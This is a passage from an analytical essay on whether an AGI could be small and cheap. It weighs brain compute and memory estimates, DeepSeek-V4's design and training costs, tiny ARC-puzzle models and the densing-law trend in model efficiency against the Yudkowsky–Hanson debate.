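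Modern chips may also be a poor match for the brain's kind of computation. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* estimates that reproducing a lifetime of learning on graphics processors would take 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> operations, partly because these processors move data slowly compared with how fast they calculate. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, likewise raises Carlsmith's figure about thirtyfold, on the grounds that the brain is highly efficient. Byrnes also starts from Carlsmith's report but adjusts its figure downward.

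None of this supports Yudkowsky's desktop estimate. The 2008 desktop in the earlier example is 200 times slower than the bottom of Carlsmith's range and 20,000 times slower than his central figure. Carlsmith warns, however, that his methods do not give the minimum compute needed, because the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's way. The brain is evidence that a certain amount of compute is probably enough, but less might also work.

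### How much a brain stores

Estimates of the brain's memory vary even more. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* gives about 10<sup>15</sup> bytes, or roughly one byte per synapse if the number of synapses is at the high end of estimates. In his 2023 essay, Byrnes initially put the information an adult has learned at no more than about 10 gigabytes. He guessed the compressed size of the kind of knowledge found in a language model, then scaled up because he thought such knowledge occupies perhaps a tenth of the cortex.

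Byrnes later raised the limit to 100 gigabytes because of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books almost word for word. That would be about 3 gigabytes of well-compressed text, and possibly much more if Peek remembered details of the pages. The new limit is more than the 16 gigabytes of memory that Byrnes assumed for a gaming card, but he still concluded that one card would probably be enough to run an AGI.

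The two estimates differ by a factor of 10,000 largely because one is of capacity and the other is of useful content. Byrnes suggests that a learner may need a lot of spare capacity to track many guesses about the world, most of which turn out to be wrong. If so, an AGI could need a large memory while it learns and a much smaller one afterward. But nobody has measured how much an adult brain knows, so biology is weak evidence that an AGI could work with a small memory.

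### Whether evolution's search counts as compute

The lifetime figures leave out evolution, which produced the genome. Zador describes evolution as an outer loop of learning around the inner loop of each animal's life, with the number of offspring as the reward. He thinks training an artificial network has to do the work of both loops, so comparing a training run with one human lifetime is unfair to the network.

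Evolution, the outer loop, used an enormous amount of compute. Suppose that 10<sup>15</sup> animals each lived for a year with a brain like a honeybee's, which has about a billion synapses, and that each synapse passed on one signal a second, counted as one FLOP. The total would be about 3 × 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP, or 1.5 million times the compute for GPT-4. Zador writes of "countless quadrillions of individuals", so the real total was probably larger.

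Evolution's computation is relevant to how much computation it would take to find a design for AGI, but it is a poor estimate of that amount because evolution was a blind search and was not aiming at intelligence. Researchers can also copy some of its results without repeating the search. Zador notes that the structure of the visual cortex partly inspired convolutional networks. Evolution's computation does not make the design longer, since everything that natural selection passed on through the DNA fits in 775 megabytes. Nor does it add to the computation needed to train an AGI once somebody has the design.

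Anyone who counts evolution should also count all the failed experiments that came before GPT-4 and the human effort behind its training text. Byrnes doubts that evolution contributed much. He accepts that it fine-tuned the brain's architecture and settings, but thinks a small team could work these out by trial and error. The results on compressed networks make his view less certain, since they show how much ability a few thousand well-chosen numbers can contain.

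### Later tests of Byrnes's claims about language models

Byrnes's case also depends on what language models cannot do, and later evidence bears on some of his statements from 2025. He wrote that these models get almost all their power from imitating human text, which cannot take them beyond what people already know. In 2026, Ficek and colleagues' programming model outscored the best human contestant on that year's olympiad problems, though in an unofficial run. Reinforcement learning and repeated attempts can therefore take a model beyond the best people in at least one narrow field, where a computer can check the answers.

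He also argued that performance could scale quite differently with compute under a new kind of algorithm, and cited the gap between LSTMs and transformers. Later experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support this argument, but the advantage they found grows with compute, so it is little help to an AGI trained on a gaming card.

Other claims are harder to test. Byrnes expected language models to remain research tools, like search engines, and never become autonomous researchers. The difference is partly one of degree, since a model can do more and more of the work while people still choose the questions. His clearest test is whether an AI can found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. If a language model did this, Byrnes would be wrong about what language models can do, but his argument from the cortex could still be right, since a simpler design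 might do the same with far less compute.

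## How complex today's most general AI systems are

Hanson said that the best evidence in his dispute with Yudkowsky would be the complexity of systems that are both strong and broad. Large language models are the broadest systems that people have built, but the leading companies do not even disclose how many parameters their models have, as *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* points out. The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes far more. Its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, V4-Flash and the larger V4-Pro. DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro's reasoning is about three to six months behind that of the best closed models of the time, so it is a reasonable stand-in for them.

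### DeepSeek-V4 on the five measures

| Sense of "compact" | V4-Pro | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Short code | Probably thousands of lines for the core design, and far more for the software around it | Carmack expects tens of thousands of lines for AGI |
| Small memory | 1.6 trillion parameters, about 800 gigabytes | GPT-3: 175 billion parameters, about 350 gigabytes |
| Little compute | About 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, 10<sup>11</sup> per token to run | GPT-3: 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> to train |
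| Few key ideas | Three main changes from the previous design, or at least 14 methods in all | Yudkowsky in 2011: about ten still missing |
| Understood working | DeepSeek can explain some parts, but not two methods that kept training stable | Yudkowsky hoped for careful programming |

V4-Pro is a mixture of experts. Most of its layers have 384 small networks, called experts, and a router that picks six of them for each token, so the model uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters at a time. The experts hold nearly all the parameters, and DeepSeek stores the experts' parameters at four bits each, which gives the figure of 800 gigabytes.

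The compute figures are estimates. V4-Pro's pre-training on 33 trillion tokens took 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion operations, or 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup>, by the 6*ND* rule from the scaling-law experiments, with only the active parameters counted. This excludes the extra computation for long texts and everything after pre-training. The 2008 desktop in the earlier example would need about six million years to do that many operations.

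Running the model takes much less arithmetic. At two operations per active parameter, each token takes about 98 billion operations. An old desktop like this one doesn't have enough memory to run the model, but if it did, it could do that arithmetic in two seconds. Speed would then be the next obstacle, because an answer that filled the 384,000 tokens DeepSeek allows in the most thorough mode would take at least nine days.

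DeepSeek also saved compute through better design. In ordinary attention, the work grows quickly with the length of the text. V4 uses two kinds of attention to reduce this work. One merges the stored entries for every four tokens into one and then reads only the most relevant merged entries. The other merges the entries for every 128 tokens and reads all the merged entries, about 7,800 for a text of a million tokens. At that length, V4-Pro needs 27% of the arithmetic per token and a tenth of the memory for stored entries that its predecessor, V3.2, needed. DeepSeek wants to use the savings for longer texts and longer reasoning, which fits Sutton's remark about fancy algorithms that scale.

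Code is harder to measure. DeepSeek built V4-Flash, with 284 billion parameters, and V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion, from one design. Going from the smaller model to the larger mainly meant changing about a dozen settings, such as the number of layers (from 43 to 61) and experts per layer (from 256 to 384). The network became more than five times larger while its description stayed almost the same length, so Carmack's measure still seems to favor short code.

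The surrounding software is much longer. DeepSeek wrote special programs for its chips, a system for spreading training over many machines, and another that resumes work after a hardware failure. Most of this software exists because the network is so large. A design that needed little compute would probably also need less of this code.

The number of ideas in the model depends on how finely they are counted. DeepSeek lists three main upgrades: the compressed attention, a new way to connect layers, and a different optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters). A fuller count also includes the transformer, the mixture of experts, predicting more than one token at a time, two fixes for unstable training, fine-tuning on examples, reinforcement learning, a model that grades answers, learning from several teachers, and training with four-bit numbers. That makes 14, counting the two kinds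 of attention separately. Few of them are as big as Pearl's work on causality, which Yudkowsky gives as an example of an insight. DeepSeek acknowledges that the architecture is "relatively complex" because the company kept many components already known to work. It plans to reduce the architecture to the essentials, so the model may have needed fewer ideas than its developers used.

### What the designers can explain

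The new connection between layers shows how well designers can understand one part of a model. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its result to a running state. V4 keeps four parallel versions of this state and learns how to mix them:

*X*<sub>next</sub> = *B* *X* + *C* *F*(*A* *X*)

*X* is the set of four versions, and *F* is the function the layer computes. *A* combines the four versions into one input for the layer, *C* distributes the result among them, and *B* mixes the old versions. An earlier form of this method often became unstable when developers stacked many layers. DeepSeek's version requires that *B* has no negative entries and that every row and column adds up to 1. Mixing therefore cannot amplify the state, however many layers there are. The designers know why this works because they derived it from a theorem about such matrices.

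DeepSeek says that the principles behind two other methods it used to train V4 remain "insufficiently understood". During training, the model's error sometimes jumped, and going back to an earlier saved version helped only for a while. The jumps came with extreme values in the expert layers, which the router seemed to make worse. DeepSeek found that it could stop the jumps by choosing the experts with a slightly outdated copy of the parameters and by limiting certain values to between −10 and 10.

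DeepSeek relies mostly on tests to learn how the finished model behaves. It asked 85 of its own developers and researchers whether V4-Pro was ready to be their main model for programming. Of these, 52% said yes and 39% leaned toward yes, but respondents also mentioned trivial mistakes and misreadings of vague requests. Such a survey can reveal these faults but not their causes. V4 therefore falls well short of what Yudkowsky hoped for, even though its designers could write down every equation in it.

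### Data, teachers and training environments

DeepSeek had to assemble training data as well as build the network. The data contains 33 trillion tokens of text, about 24 times what Chinchilla used. People at DeepSeek filtered out mass-produced web pages, added material in more languages, and favored scientific papers and other long documents. In a later phase, they added records of AI systems carrying out tasks.

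After pre-training, DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model for each of several fields, such as mathematics and programming, first on good examples and then by reinforcement learning. It then combined more than ten of these specialists into one model. To do this, the combined model writes an answer, the relevant specialist assigns probabilities for each token, and training moves the combined model's probabilities toward the specialist's.

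1a3orn suggested in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* that a single network trained as a whole is simpler than several networks trained for different purposes. By that standard, the finished V4 is simple, but the process that made it is not. That process partly supports Hanson, who by Yudkowsky's account expected each field to need its own training. The support is only partial because the specialists share one architecture and one general training run, and they end up in the same network.

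Some of the human work has shrunk. For tasks that a program can't check, the model grades answers itself using written criteria, which DeepSeek says takes only a small set of human judgments. But models learning to use a computer need somewhere to practice, so DeepSeek built a platform that runs hundreds of thousands of isolated test environments at once, from single function calls to complete virtual computers. Counting only the network's code would miss all of this, while counting every line of the platform would include a lot of ordinary data-center software that has little to do with intelligence.

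### A prediction that the code would become simple

In 2023, a commenter on 1a3orn's post thought that the first system at a new level contains many fixes that developers later remove. The commenter predicted that within two to three years, some system would match GPT-4's performance and compute efficiency with extremely simple source code, and that "0 to 2 concrete insights" would account for most of that system's difference from GPT-3. Someone set up a prediction market on the claim with a deadline of the end of 2025.

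The part about performance and efficiency came true. In DeepSeek's tests, V4-Flash reasons about as well as GPT-5.2 when given time to reason, which puts it well beyond GPT-4. Its pre-training took about 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, estimated the same way as for V4-Pro, which is an eighth of the estimate for GPT-4. V4 came out after the market's deadline, but V3.2 came out in 2025, and before post-training it scores nearly as well as V4-Flash on many tests.

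The prediction's claim about simplicity has less support. V4 kept the main parts of the V3 design and added new ones, so the architecture became more complicated. DeepSeek did simplify some other things, replacing a mixed stage of reinforcement learning with the learning from specialists and removing the need for a separate small model to decide, for example, whether a question requires a web search. But V4 is still not a simple program with at most two new insights. On this evidence the prediction was at most half right, though someone may have built a simpler system that fits it, or may find that most of V4's parts are unnecessary.

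### Tiny models that solve ARC puzzles

The pattern the commenter described did occur among much smaller models. They compete on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles François Chollet introduced in 2019 to test how well a system learns from very few examples. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder set of the same kind.

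In 2025, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model did surprisingly well with 27 million parameters. Its inventors justified its two networks with arguments from biology and a mathematical theorem. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, showed that neither was necessary. Her Tiny Recursive Model has one network with two layers and 7 million parameters. It works as follows:

1. The network takes in the puzzle, its current answer and a set of working notes, and revises the notes. It does this six times.
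2. It uses the notes to revise the answer.
3. It goes through these two steps three times, and repeats the whole procedure up to 16 times, each time starting from the latest answer and notes.

The model passes data through the same two layers so many times that it works like a network with 672 layers. Like the Universal Transformer, it saves memory by reusing its parameters.

CompressARC, the model in Liao and Gu's *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), has 76,000 parameters and learns only from the puzzle it is trying to solve. Using an idea close to Kolmogorov complexity, it looks for a short description of the puzzle. A network turns random numbers into a full set of grids, including the missing one. Training minimizes the combined length of the description of these numbers and any corrections needed to reproduce the known grids. The network's version of the missing grid is its answer.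 This takes about 20 minutes per puzzle.

| System | Parameters | Training data | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | The puzzle itself | 20% | – |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | ARC and similar puzzles | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | ARC and similar puzzles | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | General text | 15.8% | 1.3% |
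| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Undisclosed | General text | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | General text | 66.7% | 16.0% |

The small models' results are impressive for their size, but their designers knew what the test would look like. CompressARC is built to treat rotated, reflected and recolored versions of a puzzle alike, and it has special operations such as moving a pattern by one pixel. Liao and Gu used the ARC training puzzles to improve this design, although the network never trains on them. An ordinary image network trained on each puzzle in the same way solved 0.75%. CompressARC is therefore evidence that built-in knowledge can replace a lot of data and memory when every task has the same form.

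The Tiny Recursive Model also depends on how it is trained and on having a design that suits the puzzle. It trained on 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle for about three days on four data-center chips. Replacing attention with a simpler operation raised its score on difficult Sudoku puzzles from 74.7% to 87.4%, but reduced its score on large mazes from 85.3% to zero. A large language model can attempt all these puzzles and many other tasks without a change of design.

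*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) tested a published version of the model. It solved 40% of the puzzles when the researchers took a vote over its answers to 1,000 altered versions of each one, and 29.25% with a single attempt. It reached 38.25% after the first cycle of revisions, so later cycles added little. When the researchers gave it the wrong identification number for each puzzle, it solved none.

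Each puzzle's number matters because the model is not given the puzzle's example pairs when it answers. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that the model trains on those pairs and stores what it learns under the puzzle's number, so a new puzzle requires more training. In the published settings, the model stores a separate list of 512 values for each version of each puzzle. With 960 puzzles and 1,000 versions of each, that is about 490 million values, 70 times the 7 million parameters that people usually quote.

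The model is small but still hard to explain. Jolicoeur-Martineau writes that she has no theory of why repeated passes help so much more than a larger network, though she suspects that larger networks memorize the few examples too closely.

### Large models and the software around them

Grok 4, the largest model in the table, beats the small ones on both sets of puzzles. Jolicoeur-Martineau also lists a custom system built on Grok 4, which scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, about 13 points more on each than Grok 4 alone.

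*DeepSeek-V4* reports a similar effect from adding a harness, the software that passes information between a model and its task. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic questions, V4-Pro scored 37.7% by itself and 48.2% with a harness that let it search the web and run programs. The much smaller V4-Flash scored 45.1% with the same tools, more than V4-Pro without them.

Describing these models only by their parameters and training leaves out part of what they can do. Some of the gain probably comes from knowledge on the web, which the model does not have to store. The harness can be simple. The one DeepSeek uses for programming tests gives the model just two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. These scores are therefore stronger evidence that a model should not be judged in isolation than that a general system needs long code.

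### How quickly capable models are shrinking

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured how much ability developers get from each parameter. They trained a series of small reference models and used them to estimate how performance grows with size. For any other model, they could then calculate how large a reference model would have to be to do equally well. They define density as

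density = size of the equivalent reference model / actual size

A model with 2 billion parameters has a density of 3 if it does as well as a reference model with 6 billion would. Among 29 open models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, so the number of parameters needed for a fixed score fell by a factor of about 12 a year. For example, MiniCPM matched a model from about four months earlier with 2.4 billion parameters instead of 7 billion.

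If that rate continued, a model with V4-Pro's abilities would shrink from 800 gigabytes to 4, a good amount of memory for a 2008 desktop, in a little over two years, but the measurements do not justify extrapolating that far. The largest reference model had only 0.8 billion parameters, and developers may have tuned later models to the five tests in the study. The calculation also assumes that the reference model trains on one trillion tokens, so a small model trained on many more will look dense partly because its developers used more compute to train it. V4-Flash, for instance, trained on 113 tokens per parameter, compared with Chinchilla's 20.

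Factual knowledge may not fit into ever smaller models the way other abilities do. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a study by a single researcher, tested language models on about 1,300 questions that they could answer only by recalling stored facts, such as the founding year of a small museum. Among 100 open models, newer ones knew hardly more than older ones of the same size. The share of correct answers rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which could be chance, whereas the densing law would predict 1.29 points.

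With the most time to think, DeepSeek's V4-Flash scores 94.8% on a 2026 mathematics contest and the larger V4-Pro scores 95.2%, but on a test of factual recall they score 34.1% and 57.9%. Before post-training, however, V4-Flash did slightly better on the recall test than V3.2, which has more than twice as many parameters. V3.2 was probably not using its full capacity, so better training could still fit more facts into a smaller network, up to the limit of what that network can store.

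A small AGI that reasons well and looks things up therefore seems more plausible than a small one that knows a great deal.

### Whether small models depend on larger ones

Many small models, like DistilBERT, learn from the output of larger ones, so their own training compute understates the total compute needed to produce them. In programming, the smaller of Ficek and colleagues' models gained far more from imitating another model's solutions than from reinforcement learning alone.

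Learning from a teacher does not explain the whole trend. Xiao and colleagues compared several models with smaller versions that developers had made from them by distillation or by removing parts of the network, and the smaller versions usually had lower density. This suggests that better data and training methods explain much of the trend. But the teachers may still have helped, since a small model trained without one might have been even worse. V4's teachers are also a different case, because DeepSeek made each of them by training the general model further in one field. They show that a network can learn from specialists without a larger model to copy.

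CompressARC and the Tiny Recursive Model solve some puzzles that each require a new rule, and they do so without learning from a large model, so large-scale training isn't necessary for solving those puzzles. But both systems are narrow, so a better test would be to train a small general model on text that no other model had written or selected. That is getting harder because the web now contains a lot of machine-written text, and DeepSeek filters out only some of it.

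If a model fits on a laptop, its abilities fit in that much memory, whether or not it was trained using a larger one. But a small model that could not exist without a large one is no evidence that anyone could train an AGI from scratch with little compute.
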